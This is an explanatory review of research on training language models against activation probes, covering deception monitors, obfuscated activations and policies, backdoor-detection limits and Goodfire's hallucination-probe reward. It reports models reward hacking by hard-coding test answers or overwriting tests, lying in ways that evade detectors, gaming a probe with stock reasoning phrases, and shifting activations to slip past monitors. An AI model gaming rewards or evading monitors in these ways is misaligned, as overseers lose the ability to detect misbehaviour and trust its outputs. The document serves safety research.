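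Haralambiev's paper partly acknowledges this in a note on its assumptions. The proof assumes that the weights hide how the model's internal calculation works. Justifying that assumption would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling programs so that no one can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The paper leaves this step as a conjecture, and its claim that nonlinear probes also cannot help depends on it.

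In principle, someone could deliberately build a system that hides a concept in this way. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who has a complete description of a function and must decide whether an input triggers a backdoor. They proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the functions are efficiently learnable, but that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size under cryptographic assumptions that include obfuscation. This defender can inspect every intermediate value, so the result also limits monitors that read activations, except those trained on labelled examples of the trigger.

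In that result, an attacker constructs the function directly. Haralambiev suggests that ordinary training might drift toward an equally complex function, but lists the complexity of learned triggers as an open question. Kaneko's theorem makes such drift unlikely when the model learns the trigger only from labelled examples, because no efficient method, including gradient descent, can learn a pseudorandom function from examples.

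## Reinforcement learning with a deception probe in the reward

The results on sparse parity come from theory and small networks, so they don't show what happens to a language model when a monitor's score affects its reward. Several groups have now tried this, mostly with models that could cheat at programming tasks. The original probe often stopped working, but researchers could usually still detect the concept by fitting new linear probes to the language models after training.

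### Programming tasks with a loophole

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Sometimes a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) built programming tasks where reward hacking happens naturally. The model's program has to pass a set of test cases, and the model can cheat by hard-coding the expected answers. For example, a program that should add up any list of numbers might instead check whether the list is 1, 2, 3 and return 6 without adding anything.

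Taufeeque and colleagues then lowered the reward when a deception probe flagged the model's activations. They also used KL regularization, a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's.

Training has four possible outcomes. The model can be honest, it can cheat openly and trigger the probe, or it can evade the probe in one of two ways. A model with obfuscated activations writes deceptive text, but its activations no longer trigger the probe. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model's rule for choosing responses. A model with an obfuscated policy writes deceptive text that the probe misses, typically because the text includes a justification for the cheating.

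A researcher can tell the two kinds of evasion apart by having the original model read the trained model's responses and applying the same probe to both models' activations. The text is the same, so any difference in score comes from changes inside the trained model.

| Outcome | Does the model cheat? | Probe on the original model | Probe on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | no | quiet | quiet |
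| Openly deceptive | yes | fires | fires |
| Obfuscated policy | yes | quiet | quiet |
| Obfuscated activations | yes | fires | quiet |

In these tasks, the model's representations drifted gradually during training, with or without the probe penalty, and this drift produced the obfuscated activations. The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. Training could produce honest models when the penalty and the KL regularization were both strong enough.

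### When honesty pays

An earlier experiment from the same research group shows why both settings matter. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a linear probe as a lie detector when labelling training data. The reward was 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie that the detector missed, and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector caught a share *p* of all lies, whatever their wording, the average reward for a lie would be 2 − 3*p*, which is higher than the reward for a truthful answer only if *p* is below one third. But a model that tries many responses during training can find lies that the detector tends to miss. Some of Cundy and Gleave's models ended up lying in more than 85% of their answers, while others became honest because the detector was accurate enough or the KL regularization was strong enough.

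We can work out the effect of KL regularization exactly in a simple case. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes response *y*, π(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training maximises the average of

R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where β is the strength of the regularization. At the best policy, this quantity is the same for every response, because otherwise moving some probability to a response with a higher value would raise the average. It follows that π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β).

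Suppose the original model tells an undetected lie once in 1,000 responses and otherwise tells the truth. Cundy and Gleave's reward for such a lie is 1 higher than for the truth, so training multiplies the odds of lying by e^(1/β).

| β | Factor by which the odds of lying grow | Share of lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

A larger penalty for caught lies would not change these figures, because the detector misses these lies. A better detector would leave fewer lies undetected. If undetected lies made up only one in a million of the original model's responses, their share at β = 0.1 would be about 2% instead of 96%.

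The detector's pattern of errors also matters. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. In their main setting, cheating earned 3.5 points and a flag from the monitor subtracted 3. If the monitor caught 90% of cheating, a cheat would earn 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, because it succeeded about 35% of the time and sometimes caused a false alarm. Cheating would again earn more than an honest attempt if the monitor's detection rate fell below about 75%.

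Real probes did badly in this setting, and most runs ended in cheating. Wong and colleagues compared them with artificial monitors that randomly flipped 10% or 30% of the correct labels. The artificial monitors did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training, because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit.

### The policy-gradient argument

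Taufeeque and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the penalty should encourage obfuscated policies but not obfuscated activations. It depends on how reinforcement learning computes its updates. Let *θ* stand for the model's weights, r(y) for the reward from the tests, s(y) for the probe's score on the model's activations as it writes *y*, and λ for the strength of the penalty. Leaving out the KL term, the average reward is

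Σ π(y) · [r(y) − λs(y)], summed over all responses *y*.

The weights affect this sum in two ways, because both π(y) and s(y) depend on them. The gradient with respect to *θ* therefore has two parts:

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − λs(y)] · ∇log π(y) − λ Σ π(y) · ∇s(y).

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe the same split in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The first part changes how likely the model is to write each response, and the second changes the probe's score without changing the response's text. Policy-gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, use only the first part because they treat the reward as a number that comes from outside the model.

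Suppose a weight *b* adds a constant to the probe's score without affecting the model's output. In the first part, ∇log π(y) is zero for *b*, so a policy gradient never changes *b*. In the second part, the gradient for *b* is −λ. A method that uses both parts therefore lowers *b* at every step until the probe no longer flags anything.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a very similar result for a training procedure that did send gradients through the probe. When the probe was held fixed, harmful and benign activations shifted in the same direction until the harmful ones fell on the benign side of the cutoff.

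The argument does not apply to methods that send gradients through the probe. Even for a pure policy gradient, it rules out only a direct push on the activations. Most weights in a language model affect both the activations and the output. Suppose an update makes response *y* more likely by moving the weights a small step along ∇log π(y). The probe's score s(y′) on another response *y′* then changes by roughly the step size times the dot product of ∇log π(y) and ∇s(y′), which need not be zero.

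The indirect effect could be systematic, because a model's activations determine what it writes. Suppose a model tends to write innocent-looking explanations when its activations are on the honest side of the cutoff. An update that makes such explanations more likely might move the activations to that side, even when the code is still a cheat.

The text also affects the activations, because a transformer computes each activation from the tokens so far. A policy gradient can therefore favour words that lower the probe's score later in the response. If those words also lower the score on the original model's activations, the comparison in the first table will classify the result as an obfuscated policy.

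### Testing the argument

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) compares training in which the score from a monitor for reward hacking changes only the reward with training in which the gradient passes through the monitor. The monitor is a small network that reads the sequence of activations up to the current token. Ustaomeroglu and Qu built it from the activations of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B before that model had learned to cheat, then trained the model on programming tasks with a flawed grader.

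To test the monitor afterwards, they ran the same set of known cheating responses through each trained model. The monitor still flagged nearly all of them in models from the runs that changed only the reward, but its original alarm rules flagged none in models trained with gradients through the monitor. Fel and colleagues similarly found that their original probes stayed largely reliable as long as no gradient flowed through the score.

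Wong and colleagues found the opposite. They used only a reward penalty, but the probe's average score on the same text was 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it read the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. The models first learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed even when it read the original model's activations. The changes in their own activations that lowered the probe's score came later, after cheating had become common.

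The training method may help explain this timing. It compares 16 responses to the same problem and favours those that score better than the rest. Once nearly all the responses cheat and pass the tests, they differ mainly in whether the probe flags them. The penalty then dominates the update, which strengthens any indirect effect on the activations.

When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, the activations did not drift away from the probe, though some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. This suggests that the penalty caused the drift, but the comparison is imperfect because dropping responses also changes what the model learns from.

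Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor held cheating close to zero, so the later stage never began, which may partly explain why these results differ. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on examples of cheating from three earlier runs, and its score fell even though it largely prevented cheating. This happened in new runs with the training data in a different order, where the probe's score on the same text fell by 0.32. When they repeated the three original runs with the probe in place, its score did not fall. The safest conclusion is that a policy gradient puts much less pressure on activations than a gradient through the probe does, but the pressure is not always zero.

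### Drift without a penalty

Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations drift even without a penalty, which makes evasion harder to diagnose. If a probe stops working during reinforcement learning, the penalty may not be the cause. Training changes the weights to improve task performance, and the task reward gives no incentive to keep representing a concept along the same direction.

The amount of drift varies widely. Before testing the monitor as a training signal, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used it on a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to cheat during 360 steps of reinforcement learning without a monitor. In a set of 553 responses, it flagged every one that cheated and raised only 14 false alarms. Its AUROC on individual tokens was 0.995.

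*Drop the Act* (2026) reports a similarly stable probe, which detects reasoning that a model writes for show after settling on an answer. The training procedure uses the probe to filter responses. Such reasoning became less common, while the fixed probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000. Its AUROC was also 1.000 on models trained without the filter.

Ordinary fine-tuning can cause more drift than this. In Duan's experiments, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 after a model update in 57% of tests of probes for private information, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusal. These figures include updates that only compressed the model, which did little damage.

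Duan repaired the probes without labels by running the same texts through the old and new models, fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and then applying the old probe. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70. The result supports the earlier evidence from retrained probes that the concept had mostly just moved.

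Drift sometimes reverses a probe's direction, which puts its AUROC well below 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 ranks a random honest response above a random deceptive one 70% of the time, so reversing the sign of its score gives an AUROC of 0.7. This is evidence that a linear probe can still detect the concept. If the model had instead re-encoded the concept as the XOR of two balanced bits, every linear probe on those bits would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Without fresh labels, though, an operator can't tell that the direction has reversed, and the monitor will flag the wrong responses.

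### Evasion by attackers and by the model itself

Methods other than reinforcement learning can also produce obfuscated activations. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can evade several kinds of activation monitor, though some probe designs are harder to evade than others. They also found that evasion made a model worse at a complex task. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner in which models' representations shifted when a probe's score made up most of the reward.

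There is also evidence that probes can keep working when a text-only monitor fails. *A False Average* (2026) studied cheating responses whose reasoning had been rewritten to look innocent. When Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters gave verbal judgments, they separated these responses from honest solutions with AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.69. Linear probes on the same models' activations reached 0.94 and 0.98.

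These probes read the activations of the model that judges the responses, not the one that wrote them. They may detect the rewritten reasoning that disguises the cheating more than the cheating itself. When the 8-billion-parameter model saw only the actions, without that reasoning, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.78. Nobody had trained a model to evade these probes, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform as part of a reward.

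A model might also be able to change its activations without any training against a monitor. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) tested this on 25 open models. Each model copied out a sentence while instructed to think, or not to think, about an unrelated concept such as bread. The models scored between 0.059 and 0.538 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined six measures of control, and larger or newer models did not generally score higher. Most could strengthen a concept on request and adjust how strong it was, but none could confine the change to a chosen layer. A monitor that reads several layers would therefore be harder for them to avoid.

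Kowalski and colleagues tested linear probes on nine models. The probes caught most cases in which the model was told to think about the concept. They caught only 5% to 21% of the cases in which it was told not to think about it, with a cutoff that gave 1% false alarms. Three more complex monitors also missed most of these cases.

The simplest explanation for this apparent evasion is that the models represented the concept only weakly. The instruction usually lowered the signal to about its level when the concept had not been mentioned. A model can copy a sentence without thinking about bread, but deceiving someone requires it to use information about what it is hiding. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), which gave models feedback on their activations during a conversation, also reports only limited control.

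Even limited control by a model over its internal representations could weaken the policy-gradient argument. If what the model writes in its reasoning can change how strongly it represents a concept, a policy gradient can reinforce that text even when no gradient passes through the probe.

### What newly trained probes found

Most of these experiments did not measure the readout degree before and after training. Wong and colleagues, for example, measured drift as a change in the score of one fixed probe, which does not show why the score fell. *The Obfuscation Atlas* has the same limitation, because it defines obfuscated activations only by whether the original detector still fires. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's result after direct training against the monitor could come from a uniform shift in the monitor's scores, which a new cutoff would correct. Cundy and Gleave's detector always read the original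 model's activations, so it could not detect any change in how the trained model stored deception. Kowalski and colleagues did not train models against monitors.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* comes closer to measuring degree. After training against a fixed linear probe, new linear probes for harmfulness had AUROCs of 0.88 on Mistral-7B and 0.90 on a version of Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. This fits the shift the researchers observed, since a shift leaves the degree unchanged. After training against a group of 16 nonlinear probes, new linear probes still had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.87. If the required AUROC is 0.84, the readout degree was therefore 1 both before and after training.

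Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire designed their experiments around this question. They first tested the original probe, then new linear and nonlinear probes at the same layer, and then probes at other layers. In their reward-hacking experiments, sending gradients through the probe made the original probe much worse at detecting the concept, even though the model cheated less. A new linear probe could still detect it. The same was true when they trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to rely less on whether an answer agrees with the user.

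The clearest rise in readout degree comes from an image classifier. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2 to tell land birds from water birds on pictures where the background always matched the type of bird. At the ninth layer they applied LEACE, which makes the average activation the same for land and water backgrounds. They let every weight in the network change during training. Afterwards, the original linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.44 at that layer and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98.

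The averages no longer differed much, but the covariances did, so a quadratic monitor could detect the background. The readout degree at that layer was therefore above 1 for any required AUROC above 0.59. This network used a nonlinear encoding when trained with LEACE in place, a possibility Belrose and colleagues had left open.

However, no probe reward produced this encoding. LEACE removed the linear signal directly. Fel and colleagues show that layers built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, already carry some quadratic information. Training strengthens it if researchers keep refitting the linear erasure. The later layers also turned the quadratic signal back into a linear one, so linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

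## Rewarding a model with a hallucination probe

Most of the experiments so far used a probe to penalise bad behaviour, but *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward good behaviour. The team, at Goodfire, trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to repair its own hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The probes still worked after this training, and the result became part of a debate about whether developers should train on a model's internals at all.

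### From a false claim to a reward

Checking a factual claim usually takes a web search, which is too expensive to repeat for the millions of responses in a training run. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards, replaces this search-based fact-checker with probes that imitate it. A "feature" here is information that a probe can read from the activations.

Gemma answered about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and looked them up on the web. It found that 23% of roughly five million claims were unsupported. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the repairs. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini's labels to train four probes. One finds claims in a text, one predicts whether a claim is false, one grades corrections and one grades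 retractions.

Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model in training answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer. The first two probes read the copy's activations and flag claims that are probably false.
3. The model in training sees each flagged claim in a separate context and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
4. The frozen copy reads each attempt, and the probe for corrections or retractions predicts from the copy's activations whether the attempt succeeded.
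5. That prediction becomes the reward, with some adjustments. The frozen copy also judges the text, and an unreadable attempt earns −0.2 while a vague one earns 0. A retraction can earn at most 0.65, because retracting is easier than correcting.
6. A policy-gradient update favours the attempts that scored above average for the same claim. KL regularization keeps the model close to a recent version of itself.

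In one test answer, the trained model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. The Commission blocked it in 2019. After the probes flagged the claim, the model wrote that it was not aware of a blocked deal in 2005 and advised the reader to check. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction.

In step 4, the probe runs on a copy of the model whose weights are frozen, so the reward depends only on the text of the attempt. Two versions of the model that write the same words get the same reward, however different their activations are. But in Wong and colleagues' experiments, the probe ran on the model being trained, so a shift in its activations could raise the reward.

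Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model removes the reward for obfuscated activations. The model could still learn an obfuscated policy, writing text that fools the probe, as some of Cundy and Gleave's models did with their lie detector.

### Where the 58% comes from

The paper's headline result, 58% fewer hallucinations, is for the trained model together with the probes, which keep running while the model answers. Whenever they flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible repairs, a probe helps choose the best one, and that repair goes into the answer before the model continues. The table gives averages per answer, calculated from Prasad and colleagues' detailed results.

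| Set-up | False claims written | Repaired | True claims wrongly changed | Errors left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – | – | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | – | – | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with probes and repairs | 13.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with probes and repairs, best of 32 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 58% |

More than half of the reduction therefore requires no training. Even the original model's repairs, which usually fail, make it write fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Training by itself accounts for 10%, which is a side effect because the reward covers only the repairs and not the original answers.

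Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform called Silico, which costs $1,000 a month according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. The product page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, attributes the 58% to using interpretability to guide training and does not mention the probes that run afterwards.

### Side effects

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not hallucinate less simply by saying less. With repairs inserted, the number fell to about 59. Gemini compared about 1,000 pairs of answers without repairs and chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

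These checks don't capture a problem that appears in the detailed results. About one in eight flagged claims is true. The model kept these true claims 29% to 44% of the time before training, but almost never afterward. This happened because the researchers trained the two reward probes only on repairs of false claims, and an attempt that keeps the claim earns no reward, so the model learned to give up any claim the monitor flagged. In about 3% of answers with repairs inserted, a mistaken repair disrupted the rest of the text. In one such answer, the model wrote that it did not know of a real court case it had just described, then went on discussing the case and retracting what it said.

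Gemini also labelled the data for the probes and did the final grading. If it made a systematic error, the probes could learn the error and the evaluation would count it as success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind unlikely.

### Did the probes still work?

At test time the probes ran on the trained model's own activations, so any drift in those activations would affect them. The performance of the monitor for false claims hardly changed. It detected 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 1.2 to 1.3 per answer.

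This is good evidence that drift was small, but training did not reward the model for writing false claims that this monitor missed. The reward applied only to what the model wrote after a flag.

The two reward probes are the better test because training did optimise against their scores. Prasad and colleagues used them to select the best of 32 repairs. The selected repairs succeeded 55.3% of the time when the probes ran on the trained model's activations and 55.5% when they ran on the frozen copy's.

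However, this comparison could have shown at most a moderate loss, because even with a single attempt and no selection, the model repaired 52% of the false claims that the monitor caught. Selection mattered more for corrections, whose share rose from 17% to 23% with either set of activations. The test also depends only on how a probe ranks the repairs, so it would not detect a shift that raised or lowered every score equally.

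### An outside test with a worse outcome

No outside group appears to have published a reproduction. The closest test is a Stanford course project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on puzzles where it had to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A linear probe separated correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used the probe's score as the only reward, computing it on a separate copy of the model that they replaced with the latest version each round.

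In 100 training steps, the probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the score from an exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every response came to use stock phrases of careful reasoning such as "let me analyze this step by step", whether or not the equation was right. Correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to contain such phrases, and the model learned to produce them without the mathematics. This did not happen when Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the checker's.

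Several differences could explain why Gemma did better. Its KL regularization was 20 times as strong, and its reward probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded repairs, including many plausible failures. Gemma could also earn a reward by admitting that it did not know the answer, an option the puzzle task did not offer.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports another negative result, in robotics. It scored a robot controller's possible actions using the controller's internal features. Selecting actions with much higher scores did not make the robot succeed more often.

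### Does pressure always ruin the tool?

The argument over Goodfire's approach began with *Intentional design*, an essay in which the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, compared current training to an expensive lottery ticket and proposed guiding it with interpretability. Satya Benson (2026) objected in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

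The objection is older than Goodfire's work. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique", because developers need interpretability to tell when a model is misbehaving. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) raised the same concern about its own method, noting that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target.

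Goodfire's experiment counts against the strongest version of this view, because two probes remained useful after serving as the reward for 360 steps. It can't show what happens "eventually". Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might change the result, and *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary, calls it "only a first data point".

The experiment shows that honest repairs were easier to learn than text that fools the probes. It does not support the summary's further conclusion that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations, because the frozen copy meant that changing representations earned no reward.

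### When might it be safe?

The opposing view is that the danger depends on the details, including how the signal enters training. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models. But he argues that a system could avoid the problem if the reward cannot directly change the part that the interpretability tool reads. He is describing a brain-like design in which beliefs and desires are learned separately, and he takes no position on Goodfire.

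Goodfire's frozen copy meets a similar condition, since the reward never changes the weights that the reward probes read during training. But none of the paper's comparisons trains a model while the probe reads that model's own activations, so we can't tell how much the frozen copy contributed. A few days after publishing, Byrnes added the caveat that if a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm comes up by chance, training will reinforce it. The stock phrases in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment spread in a similar way, although that model was not being deceptive.

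Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. A probe used in the reward therefore only needs to be robust enough to make evasion harder than the desired behaviour. He also points out that all training optimises some imperfect measure, and he sees no reason in principle to allow measures of behaviour but forbid measures of internals.

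Both points fit Goodfire's results. Before training, Gemma corrected 4% of the false claims that the monitor caught and properly retracted 13%. After 60 steps it retracted 50%, so it quickly learned the easier honest response. The correction rate rose more slowly, reaching 17% by the end of training. A text-based reward did worse. When the researchers used Gemma's own written grades as the reward in an earlier version of the project, it hallucinated more.

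### Keeping a detector out of training

Critics of Nanda's argument replied that the central issue is whether developers still have a held-out detector, one they never use in training and keep for checking the result. If a model trained against its internals stops showing signs of bad behaviour, the signs may only have become invisible, and nobody can tell without a detector that training has not affected. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts may still work, and researchers should find out which ones do.

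In Goodfire's experiment, the main held-out check was Gemini with web search. Gemini graded the trained model's answers without using the model's activations, so changes to those activations could not mislead it. The monitor for false claims was only partly held out, because Goodfire used its score to select claims for training but not to compute the reward.

This check is possible because people can look up facts. It would be much harder for a concept such as deception, where the developer may have no outside source for the truth. In the discussion thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, one critic predicted that Goodfire's policy of training against the available measurements would make interpretability harder overall. McGrath replied that he would endorse such techniques in a risky setting, such as training a frontier model, only with a strong solution for keeping training and testing separate.

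### What the surviving probes say about degree

The probe for false claims is fairly simple, though it is not a polynomial. It has 16 attention heads. In each head, one weighted sum of the activation's entries determines a token's weight, and another gives the token a score. Each head takes the weighted average of the scores, and the probe adds up these averages. The probe therefore uses 32 weighted sums per token. If the token weights were fixed, it would be linear in the normalized activations.

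The monitor's steady performance is therefore evidence that falsehood stayed readable by something close to a linear probe. It is stronger evidence than a retrained probe would give, because a fixed probe fails even if training only changes where the concept is represented. But the evidence covers only the false claims that the monitor caught. The monitor missed almost 40% of them both before and after training, and Gemma may represent the falsehood of those missed claims in another form or not at all.

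Training also put little pressure on the readout degree to rise. The trained model's next-token probabilities stayed close to the original's, with an average KL divergence below 0.02 per token, and nothing rewarded a change in the activations.

Nanda expects more trouble from probes that developers keep retraining during a run, because retraining puts pressure on "the property of being probeable" itself. Retrained linear probes can find a concept again after it moves to another direction, but they might keep missing it if its encoding becomes nonlinear.

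Earlier results are mixed. Honesty stayed linearly readable in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, but Fel and colleagues' image classifier switched to a quadratic signal under linear erasure. A direct test on Gemma would apply the reward probes to the model being trained, refit them throughout a longer run with weaker KL regularization, and then compare new linear and quadratic probes with those fitted before training.
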